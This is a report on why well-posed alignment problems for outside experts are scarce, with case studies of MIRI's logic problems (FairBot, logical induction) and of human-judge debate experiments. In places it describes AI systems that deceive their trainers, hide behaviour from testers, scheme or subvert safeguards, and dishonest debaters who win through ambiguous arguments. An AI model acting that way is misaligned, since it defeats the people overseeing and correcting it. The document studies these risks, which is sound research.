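# Entry problems for outside experts in AI alignment: why well-posed ones are scarce and what attempts to supply them have achieved

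## What an entry problem is and why alignment has had few

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. A few small institutes began this work in the 2000s, and AI companies, universities and governments now employ people to do it. Many of its questions resemble those in older fields. Computer scientists have long studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a stronger party, economists have theories about advisers who know more than their clients, and psychologists know a good deal about when people misjudge evidence. Alignment researchers have therefore tried, on and off for more than a decade, to interest people from those fields in alignment.

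Suppose a professor of complexity theory comes to accept that alignment matters and asks what to work on. A graduate student in mathematics asked this in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum thread called *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*. The student worked on graph theory and computational complexity (the study of how much time and memory a problem requires), and had taken a semester of machine learning and read about five safety papers without finding anything appealing. People suggested textbooks on learning theory, Judea Pearl's work on causality, several research programmes and their own papers, but few of the replies contained a problem the student could sit down and solve. The student liked to ask whether an algorithm of a given speed exists for a given mathematical task, and found that most of the work in AI safety was the earlier step of turning a messy question into a mathematical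 one. A professor has more to lose than a student from a wrong start, because she would be setting aside research that is already going well.

### Four tests

An entry problem is one that an outside expert can start on with existing skills and little knowledge of alignment. An outside expert here means an established researcher in a field other than machine learning who has not worked on alignment. A problem has to pass four tests to qualify.

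1. The expert can state it in the terms of her own field.
2. A neutral third party can tell whether a proposed solution succeeds.
3. She can work on it without a full picture of what makes alignment hard.
4. Someone can give a case for relevance, meaning an argument that a solution would reduce risk from AI.

In this report, a problem is "well-posed" if a neutral third party who has the statement and a proposed solution could consistently determine whether the solution works. The wording follows the definition of "concrete" in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *What's the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI*, in which a user called agg asked readers for the simplest concrete unsolved problem in their preferred area of alignment. "Explain this theory in a good way" does not count. By "simplest" agg meant, ideally, that someone has already solved every version with a weaker condition.

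One reader pointed to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series by the researcher Neel Nanda. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, piece by piece, what a neural network computes internally.) Another reader doubted that the series met the standard, citing its suggestion to search a catalogue of neurons in small models for interesting ones. A newcomer can start on that task at once, but two people could disagree about whether someone had finished it. The word "concrete" in a title often means only that the reader will know what to do first. Nobody in the exchange claimed that the whole list failed, and agg thought some of its problems looked interesting.

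The four tests conflict with one another. An invented example is the aim "the model should not mislead us". It is relevant, because people cannot correct a capable system that misleads them about what it is doing. But it fails the other three tests. It does not specify whether a true but selective answer, an honest mistake, or a correct answer that the reader misunderstands would count as misleading, so no third party could judge a solution. It belongs to no particular discipline. And to decide which reading matters, the expert would need a view about what sort of system will be dangerous and why, which she lacks.

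In a narrower version of the problem, an adviser knows ten facts about a project, each favourable or unfavourable, and reports all ten to a listener, who will fund the project only if enough of the reports are favourable. The adviser gains an amount G if she funds it. The listener checks one of the ten reports at random, and if it is false, she refuses the money and fines the adviser P. What is the smallest fine that removes any reason to lie?

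An economist can solve this in a few lines. Suppose the project falls one favourable fact short. An honest adviser gets nothing. An adviser who misreports one fact gains G nine times in ten and pays P the tenth time, for an average of 0.9G − 0.1P, which is zero or less once P reaches 9G. A project that falls further short needs more lies, which the random check is more likely to catch, so 9G is enough there too. With n facts, the answer is (n − 1)G. Another economist can verify this, and neither needs to know anything about AI.

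To apply this result to the original aim, one has to assume that a language model weighs a fine against a gain as the adviser does, that somebody knows how large the gain is, and that people are misled only by false statements, never by a selective choice of true ones. One also has to assume that the overseer can verify a fact without the model's help, which fails in the case that worries people most, a system whose claims no human can check. Dropping that last assumption would bring the problem closer to the real one but make it harder to state. Some alignment researchers suspect that most of the problems outsiders find tractable are the wrong ones.

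### Why such problems are scarce

Alignment researchers do not agree on what needs solving. Most of them work within a research agenda, a programme of linked problems based on one view of what makes alignment hard, and these views conflict. In its third annual review of technical AI safety, published in 2025, the research group Arb Research listed dozens of these agendas with the assumptions behind each. The most heavily staffed agenda, adjusting a model's outputs until people like them, assumes among other things that models will not easily deceive their trainers. Researchers working on AI control instead suppose that the model is misaligned and actively trying to subvert its safeguards, and they try to get useful work out of it anyway. The problem of the lying adviser is central to their work but something of a distraction for the first group. The reviewers spent only about two hours on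 each entry and admit that they mostly caught "legible work on legible problems", so the real spread of views is probably wider.

A solution that one camp in alignment wants can be a setback for another. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three things that people mean by alignment: that a system reliably does the task its developers intend, that it does not create or worsen bad social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own that end in a takeover. Reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence, looks like an ideal entry problem for a statistician. People who worry about misinformation would welcome a solution, but people who worry about takeover may not, because a more competent model might also scheme more competently. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects,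 such as filtering training data, can serve several camps. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often the conflict arises.

Even researchers who share the worry about AI takeover disagree over which problems lead to progress. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through other groups' proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the central difficulty, which he sees as the moment when a system's abilities generalise widely but its alignment does not. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* is a forum post built around a similar dispute, between John Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt over AI control. Greenblatt thought control research could make real progress, while Wentworth thought it was tractable but would not lead to the solution. Wentworth also thought his own preferred approach was about three paradigms away from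 the right one. An outsider who asked both men what to work on would get different answers. The post's writer was unsure of remembering the exchange correctly, so it is best taken as an illustration.

The vocabulary is unsettled too. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) analyzed 172 papers on value alignment and found that their definitions of it were diverse, often shallow and in some papers absent. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), "value alignment" still has no agreed meaning. Philosophers cannot assume that the field's borders are settled either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) addresses a dispute over whether all research that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. Many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked but do not follow it in practice.

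Missing definitions make the second test harder to pass. Jha and colleagues propose asking how often a fix for hallucination also increases the abilities a model would need for scheming, and they note that nobody could state that question precisely while "alignment" covered both concerns. Other groups make finding the definition the research problem. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page by Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (roughly, the mathematics of idealised agents), presents many of the group's research problems as finding definitions or removing confusion. Such work may well be necessary, but a third party can seldom say in advance what would count as the right definition, so these problems are hard to give to an outsider.

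Alignment claims would be difficult to check even with perfect definitions. Most machine learning research shows that a system can do something, and a benchmark score is enough to show this. An alignment claim is usually that a system will not do something, under conditions that nobody has tried, perhaps while the system hides its behaviour from its testers. Aviation engineers can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment lacks the base rates and well-defined failure modes that would make such a target meaningful. Outside checking also appears to be uncommon. In a pilot that Navaie coded alone, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny (the 95 per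 cent interval runs from zero to 27.8 per cent), and researchers can hardly cite a replication of a result that they are publishing for the first time, so the zero makes outside checking look rarer than it is.

Finally, few people are equipped to narrow an alignment concern into an entry problem. Getting from "do not mislead us" to the adviser and his fine takes enough economics to know what economists can solve, and enough knowledge of alignment to know which simplifications remove what matters. A commenter in the forum thread *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones* described people who can identify directions that might reduce the risk, and then lead projects on them, as a key bottleneck. That is one person's opinion, but it is plausible.

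One reply in the 2022 thread shows how much work the narrowing takes. It concerned debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge and whose designers want honesty to be the winning strategy. The writer modelled the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. In that model, two debaters who play perfectly can lead the judge to the right answer on any question in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Complexity theorists believe this class is far larger than what the judge could settle alone. Any complexity theorist could take up this well-defined mathematics, but the next step requires someone to invent a better model. Real judges make mistakes, so a debater who is losing may gamble on a risky lie. The model leaves out this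 gamble because a deterministic algorithm always gives the same verdict on the same arguments. The writer warned the student that this was not a matter of solving "a fully formalized problem".

### Whether the field is still pre-paradigmatic

Alignment researchers call this condition pre-paradigmatic, a term they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) summarises Kuhn's account, in which a new field begins with no consensus on any theory or body of facts. Researchers then adopt one paradigm and use it to solve puzzles, until anomalies build up into a crisis and another paradigm replaces it. An entry problem is much like one of Kuhn's puzzles. Physics students find such problems at the end of every textbook chapter, because physicists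 agreed long ago on what a solution looks like. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such agreement, so nobody can write that kind of textbook for it.

One reply in the 2022 thread called AI safety "young, pre-paradigmatic" and advised the student to learn a mature neighbouring field instead. Dovetail calls alignment in general pre-paradigmatic, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often describe interpretability that way. The label is loose, and a participant in *Conversation about paradigms* remarked that most people who use it seem not to have read Kuhn or to share a precise idea of what it means.

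Calling alignment pre-paradigmatic also suggests that outsiders should wait until insiders agree on a paradigm. A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* argued instead that problems establish paradigms, because a group can agree that something does not work long before it agrees on why, and has to take seriously whoever makes it work. If so, a well-posed problem that several camps recognise would help to end the pre-paradigmatic stage.

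Some writers now reject the label "pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey argues that it never applied to interpretability, which inherited its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of networks of simple units. He grants that the field could look pre-paradigmatic to someone who regards it as a branch of machine learning, and he thinks its current approach has entered a crisis, with no satisfactory definition of a "feature", its basic unit. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 post, a former OpenAI researcher argues that alignment as a whole acquired a paradigm, "pragmatic alignment", from about 2016, in which people justified empirical work on current models by its expected consequences. The researcher thinks this paradigm failed because much of the work sped up AI development, and that no widely held definition remains under which alignment research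 is reliably good for the world. An outsider who accepts this account will find plenty of tasks but very few arguments that they are relevant to alignment.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also from 2026, is more optimistic. It doubts that alignment depends on one great conceptual discovery and expects something like air or nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions one at a time, though it allows that some essential branch of knowledge may be missing. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), work on foundations and strategy falls from 67 per cent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, which fits a field that has moved from philosophy to experiment. However, the first period contains only nine events, and the genealogy warns that its counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period's events were collected.

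This maturity is of limited use to the professor of complexity theory. The settled part of the field is mostly experimental work on large language models, which requires machine learning skills she lacks. Theoretical work may offer her more. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that learning theory, the mathematics of when a learning algorithm succeeds or fails, can help frame alignment problems in more tractable terms.

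### Lists, prizes and matching

People who want outside experts in the field have tried three remedies. A written list of problems takes the fewest resources, since one author's effort can serve any number of readers. But the author must guess what strangers can do and is seldom there when they misread a question. A prize adds money and a deadline, and requires the sponsor to decide, at least roughly, what would win. Matching takes the most resources. A mentor or funder takes on particular experts and works out with them what they might do. An expert with a mentor can rely on the mentor's picture of alignment, which makes the third test easier to meet, but she also takes on the mentor's agenda.

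The eight cases below cover all three remedies, from logic problems for mathematicians to problem lists that AI models drafted in 2026. Each case is an attempt to bring people or methods from another field to alignment research, and each has enough of a public record to show who stated the problem, what would count as a solution, who answered, and what happened to the answers. Attempts that drew no reply are less likely to leave such a record, so these cases probably make the remedies look somewhat more successful than they have been.

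## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's problems for mathematicians and logicians

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was among the first groups to write entry problems for mathematicians. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute and put most of its effort into public outreach. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly AI", a system that would keep humane values even while it rewrote its own code to become smarter. People who came to share this aim often asked for the technical research agenda, and the institute had little to show them. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, suggested defining the problems as formally as possible, which would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000. He also wanted to keep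 much of the agenda secret, for the reasons one might hide the DNA sequence of an engineered virus.

In its strategy for the next year, MIRI (2013) said it would concentrate on mathematics. It separated "philosophy problems", which nobody can yet state precisely, from "math problems", which a mathematician could start on. It hoped to turn all the philosophy into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done for information. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* gave Judea Pearl's work on causality as another precedent, but warned that such translations often leave something out. Its example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised recipe for learning from data, which some sophisticated thinkers had mistaken for a complete theory of induction.

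MIRI preferred mathematics partly because it thought mathematicians would be easier to recruit. Strategic questions about AI risk make sense only to someone who accepts several disputed assumptions. A mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a well-defined problem, and may want to solve it even without sharing MIRI's view of its importance. As evidence, MIRI mentioned that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on the institute's blog.

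During 2013 MIRI wrote up problems about decision theory, self-modifying AI, cooperation between programs, and reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. The paper on self-modification took about two months of researchers' time, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, so for the next problem Yudkowsky posted rough notes to a Facebook group and other people turned them into articles. The later *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* covered agents that behave well in situations their programmers never imagined, agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes, and how to specify values. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asked how to build a system that could paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

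### Two programs that cooperate by proof

The problem of cooperation between programs shows MIRI's approach at its best. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player 1 point more than cooperating, so two players who reason this way end up with 1 each.

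Now suppose that each player sends a computer program to play once on its behalf, and that each program can read the other's source code. A program could cooperate if and only if the other's code is identical to its own. Two copies would then get 2 each, and neither player could gain by sending a different program. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls this program IsMeBot and points out that it is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, even though comments are not executed.

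*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot reads the opponent's code and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise.

It is hard to guess what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to depend on what the other can prove about the first, and so on without end. Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let □P mean "T contains a proof of P". Löb's theorem then reads:

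If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it also proves. The argument about the two FairBots is as follows.

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The two programs have the same code and the same input, so P describes both moves.
2. FairBot cooperates whenever a proof exists that its opponent cooperates. Here the opponent is FairBot, so if P is provable, then P is true.
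3. T is strong enough to reason about what a given piece of code does. It can therefore prove the previous step, which is □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
5. A proof that the opponent cooperates therefore exists. Each program finds it and cooperates, and each player gets 2.

The programs find a short proof. It uses a technique of Kurt Gödel's to write a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then T proves "if S is provable, then P". T also proves that S is provable, because it can check the proof. So T proves P, and by step 3 P is true. This shows that if S is provable then P is true, which is what S means. So S is proved, which makes it provable, and P follows.

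If T proves no false statements, no program can get more than 2 against FairBot. A defector gets 1, because FairBot never finds a proof that it will cooperate, and a program that cooperates gets at most 2. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, and the added comment does not break it because FairBot's choice depends only on what the other program's code does. One weakness is that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could get 3 by defecting. Another is that its search may never end, which Critch addressed by proving a version of Löb's theorem for programs that look only at proofs up to a given length.

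A logician could have worked on this problem with no knowledge of AI, and another logician could have checked the result. Parts of the problem were older than MIRI. Muehlhauser found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, and his list for this one went back to 1966.

### The same theorem as an obstacle

Löb's theorem creates a problem for self-improving AI. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered a system that acts only when it can prove that the action is acceptable. Suppose it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves acceptable really is acceptable. This requires proving □P → P for many different statements P, but by Löb's theorem the system can do so only where it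 can already prove P. It could still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this obstacle and left open the more realistic case of systems that reason with probabilities.

One reader of the draft doubted that this difficulty, or anything like it, would arise in practice. Another expected researchers to solve most of the problems MIRI was working on as a side effect of more fundamental work on AI. Nobody at MIRI claimed that the obstacle would block AI. They defended it as a precise failure of standard methods and so a place to start. Yudkowsky's post argued by analogy that someone who cannot describe a perfect chess player even with unlimited computing power is confused about chess and will not get far with a limited machine.

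### Logical induction and Critch's two problems

MIRI's best-known later result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. In ordinary probability theory, anyone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them, including digits of π that nobody has computed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard for reasoners with limited time. In its model, each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 50 per cent will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from it over time.

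Suppose the reasoner charges 30 cents every day for the statement that some very distant digit of π is a 7, and that somebody eventually computes each digit. About one digit in ten should be a 7. A trader who sells one share a day would earn about 20 cents a day on average, forever, so a logical inductor's price has to settle near 10 cents. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account, calls the result a first step towards models of rational agents that must reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction. The guarantees apply only in the long run and give no measure of how good the prices are on any particular day.

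Andrew Critch, one of the authors, kept meeting mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists who wanted to know what theoretical work they could contribute. In November 2016 he wrote *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*, a page with two problems for them.

Critch's first problem is how an algorithm should determine which quantities it controls. An agent is a program that receives the code of a game and returns an action, and the game computes a score. In one of his games, the code first searches all texts up to some length k for a proof that the agent will answer 1. It sets a variable A to 1,000,000 if it finds one and to 0 otherwise. An agent that answers 1 gets A, and one that answers 2 gets A + 1,000. If the agent treats A as fixed, it answers 2 and gets 1,000. If it treats A as controlled by its answer, it answers 1 and, provided k is large enough, gets 1,000,000. So the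 agent seems to do better by counting the proof search among the things it controls. This leaves open whether it also controls a variable that someone computes by running a slightly altered copy of its code. Critch suspected that the answer involves degrees of control and asked what they should be.

The other problem is how to manage beliefs and decisions with exactly 1 GB of memory, a 1 GHz processor and 1 TB of disk space. Bayesian inference assumes unlimited computation, and logical induction is only somewhat more realistic. Critch wanted a procedure that someone could prove theorems about, and he ruled out using a bigger computer to find the best program for the small one.

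A mathematician can read both problems in an afternoon, but neither is well-posed in the sense used here, because two referees could disagree about whether a proposed definition of control was right or whether a procedure was easy enough to analyse. Critch put off most of the argument for the problems' relevance, because he thought people would decide whether to work on them mainly out of intrinsic interest. He did include a few sentences on the relevance of each, for example that an AI system whose behaviour people can predict in theory needs less testing, and so has fewer chances to go wrong before anyone knows it is safe.

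### Who came and who stayed

In 2013 MIRI held five workshops, which 35 researchers attended. Fifteen of them had a doctorate, nine of those in mathematics, and only three held a faculty position of assistant professor or higher. Nearly all were under 30. Between June and December MIRI received 227 serious applications for workshops. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended that year. MIRI had barely been in contact with about half of the 23 before. So the problems attracted people MIRI hardly knew, but few outside experts.

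Some of them kept working with MIRI. Nate Soares taught himself from textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses, came to a workshop in 2013 and later became executive director. Abram Demski, who wrote up the main result of the July workshop, was still doing research with MIRI in 2020. Patrick LaVictoire had a National Science Foundation mathematics grant while he worked on the cooperation paper. By the time of Taylor et al. (2016), a MIRI survey of eight research areas in machine learning, he and Critch both had MIRI addresses. These cases don't show that working on a puzzle persuaded anyone who would otherwise have rejected the arguments about AI risk, because people who apply to an institute devoted to Friendly AI probably take the subject seriously already.

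MIRI's review of 2013 reported that exposure to the problems had led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. He still thought, as he had argued in April, that mathematicians could contribute without caring about AI. But he now added that those who had made by far the most progress were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI, and that others could work all day on something very close to the real problem that had "no discernable value" for it. In an October 2013 conversation published by MIRI (2014), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

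### Running out of time

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new and mostly unpublished research, which sought foundations for AI that did not depend on current machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. MIRI gave up partly because he thought the field faced a deadline and MIRI was moving too slowly to meet it. He was writing about the 2017 projects, not the earlier problem lists, and MIRI's public work on the mathematics of agents continued alongside them. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, gave the institute's view that alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

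The exercises that Vivek Hebbar wrote in 2022 come from this later period and do not call for a theorem. They were the application questions for people who wanted to work with him and Soares through SERI MATS, a mentoring programme, and MIRI offered prizes, probably about $5,000, for excellent answers. In one exercise, the solver chooses an existing alignment proposal and a specific task, describes the training in detail, and picks two or three of Yudkowsky's arguments that such efforts will fail. The solver then decides whether each argument is valid in this case and, if so, explains exactly what would go wrong.

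Another exercise removes two of the usual difficulties by giving the solver an infinitely fast computer and replacing human values with the goal of maximising the amount of diamond in the universe. She has to describe a scheme that would work, preferably in detailed pseudocode, and write down every difficulty she notices. If she finds no promising scheme, she should still send in her failed ideas and her reasons for rejecting them.

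Hebbar's exercises do poorly on most of the four tests by design. They belong to no established discipline, and a judge who knows alignment has to decide what counts as excellent. In 2013 MIRI tried to remove the confusion from a problem before giving it to a mathematician, whereas Hebbar asked solvers to find the confusion themselves. Hebbar's approach makes sense as a way to choose apprentices, but the professor of complexity theory would have to learn a lot about alignment before she could write a useful answer.

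### Ill-defined or too hard

The older approach came up again in July 2026 in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum thread about mathematicians who expected AI to take their jobs and were asking what to do instead. One participant recalled MIRI's attempt to divide alignment into "fun little" problems for mathematicians and asked which were still open and still seemed to matter. Another answered that many were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a third, a working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these questions, agreed.

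The "too hard" part of the objection concerns programs, which are so complicated and varied that most general questions about them are too hard to answer. Researchers in computability theory make progress only where they find enough structure. MIRI's problems had involved proofs about programs from the start. FairBot has plenty of structure, since its rule depends only on whether a proof exists, but few programs are that simple.

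The "ill-defined" part is about questions like Critch's first problem. To decide between 1 and 2, an agent needs to know what score it would get if it answered 2. But the agent is a fixed program, so if it in fact answers 1, then "it answers 2" is a mathematical falsehood, like "7 is even". In ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood, so the question has no useful answer. Researchers would like a theory of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, called a theory of counterlogicals. The commenter argued that even listing the properties such a theory should have takes philosophical progress. He thought progress was possible if someone formalised the problems in a way that made them tractable and kept them relevant to AI. Muehlhauser had heard a related complaint in 2013, when the top researchers he approached most often told him that MIRI's work was not formal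 enough, or too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding.

Some people who replied recommended places where mathematicians could still be useful, including the Alignment Research Center, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, the mathematical programme of the British funding agency ARIA, and Resolution, a new organisation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the work on logical induction, was more pessimistic. He called alignment more of a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one in his comment in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, and doubted that anyone could feasibly point newcomers to the parts that matter. If he is right, a better-written list of problems would not help much.

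A participant in the same thread asked whether turning alignment problems into attractive mathematics had drawn in people whom the general arguments had not persuaded, or had produced obviously useful work. Judging by the workshop figures, it seems to have helped MIRI find a handful of able young researchers, but there is little sign that it brought in established ones.

The evidence on usefulness is thinner. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. An employee defending the institute to donors is hardly a neutral judge, but work on the cooperation result, at least, has continued outside MIRI. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, and he returned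 to the subject with Michael Dennis and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2022. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) builds on the FairBot paper, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument for two FairBots in an appendix. This is a respectable record for a piece of game theory, but it doesn't show that the result has made an AI system safer.

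## The call for social scientists to study human judges

MIRI wanted mathematicians because its problems were about idealised reasoners, but research on debate needed psychologists because the method depends on how well an ordinary person can judge an argument.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a limit of training AI systems on human feedback. A person who rewards a system for good answers has to recognise a good answer, and on hard questions she may not. They proposed training two systems to argue in front of her, in a game with five steps:

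1. Both systems, call them Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks whichever gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each system towards whatever wins.

Developers would run this game only during training. Afterwards they can stop at step 2 and use the answer, because a system that has learned to win debates should open with an answer it can defend.

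Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge never saw a full comparison of the two places, but if both debaters always pick their strongest point, the one line of argument they followed is evidence of how the others would have gone.

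The method is useful only if the honest debater wins. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and for some questions they could show why. Suppose Alice says there are 180 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can't count them all. Alice has to split her total into a count for the numbers below 512 and a count for the rest. Since the total is false, at least one of these counts is false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that count the same way, and after ten halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. If Alice says 172 and splits it correctly, Bob has no false count to point to.

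A judge of that debate needs only arithmetic. Few questions that people care about can be reduced to such simple steps, and on the rest a persuasive liar might beat an honest debater who argues poorly. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question. Their first experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. Two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to the classifier, and with six pixels shown, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

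### Replacing the machines with people

No AI system in 2019 could hold a real debate in English. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, therefore suggested using people instead, with two as debaters and a third as judge. This makes debate a social science experiment that requires no machine learning. They hoped to interest experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists in the question "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?"

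The experiment is difficult because the debaters must be good at winning. If the experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because most people are unpractised liars, so the debaters have to train against each other and the experimenters have to keep the ones who win. The topic is also hard to choose. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must not, and a false answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but she still needs some facts she can check. No debater should be able to settle the question with one complete proof. Irving and Askell admitted that these requirements are in tension.

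Irving and Askell had tried a few debates informally. In one game, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters drew rectangles on the hidden picture to support their claims, and at the end each could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell didn't trust this result, because a judge could catch a human liar by asking for as many details as possible in 15 seconds. They also had experts debate a question in theoretical computer science before lay judges, and even the layperson who sat in on the debate picked the liar. She had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges picked the honest expert.

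They proposed first measuring how often untrained judges side with the truth. They then wanted to know whether some people are reliably better at it, whether the skill carries over from one subject to another, whether training improves it and whether teams do better than individuals. Their model was Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which had found amateurs who beat many professionals year after year. They also suspected that debate would correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the errors of those below it.

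The invitation passes three of the four tests fairly well. A psychologist can state the question in her own terms and run the experiment without a view on what makes alignment hard. The question's relevance is also fairly clear, since a system trained on the verdicts of gullible judges will learn to fool them. This assumes that developers will use debate or something like it, but Irving and Askell expected knowledge about judges to outlast any one method, because algorithms may change and humans will not.

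A solution is hard to recognise. Anyone can count how often the judge was right within one experiment, but the question concerns the best possible debater, and the failure of a hundred dishonest debaters doesn't show that a better one would fail. Irving and Askell also didn't say how accurate a judge has to be, or what to compare that accuracy with. Sixty per cent would be an improvement for a judge who gets 50 per cent alone, but it would be alarming if someone planned to train a powerful system on the verdicts. They thought it might be easier to trust a finding that one format of debate beats another. They also said they had too little experience outside machine learning to specify all the experiments they needed, and asked social scientists to help.

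### What human judges did

The early trials were discouraging. According to UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, OpenAI's human studies found in 2020 that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on a reading-comprehension test. In 2023, debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Work from 2024 with language models as judges found no consistent benefit when the debaters lacked that advantage.

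By 2025 AI systems could do the arguing in debate experiments, so experimenters needed people only as judges. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They chose 121 claims about the disease, using criteria close to Irving and Askell's. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a claim and another argued against it over three rounds, and the judge could question both. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser.

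In a study by Carro and colleagues, 507 participants in five conditions each judged one debate. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half the judges in each condition began with a false general belief about their topic.

| Experiment | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
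| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

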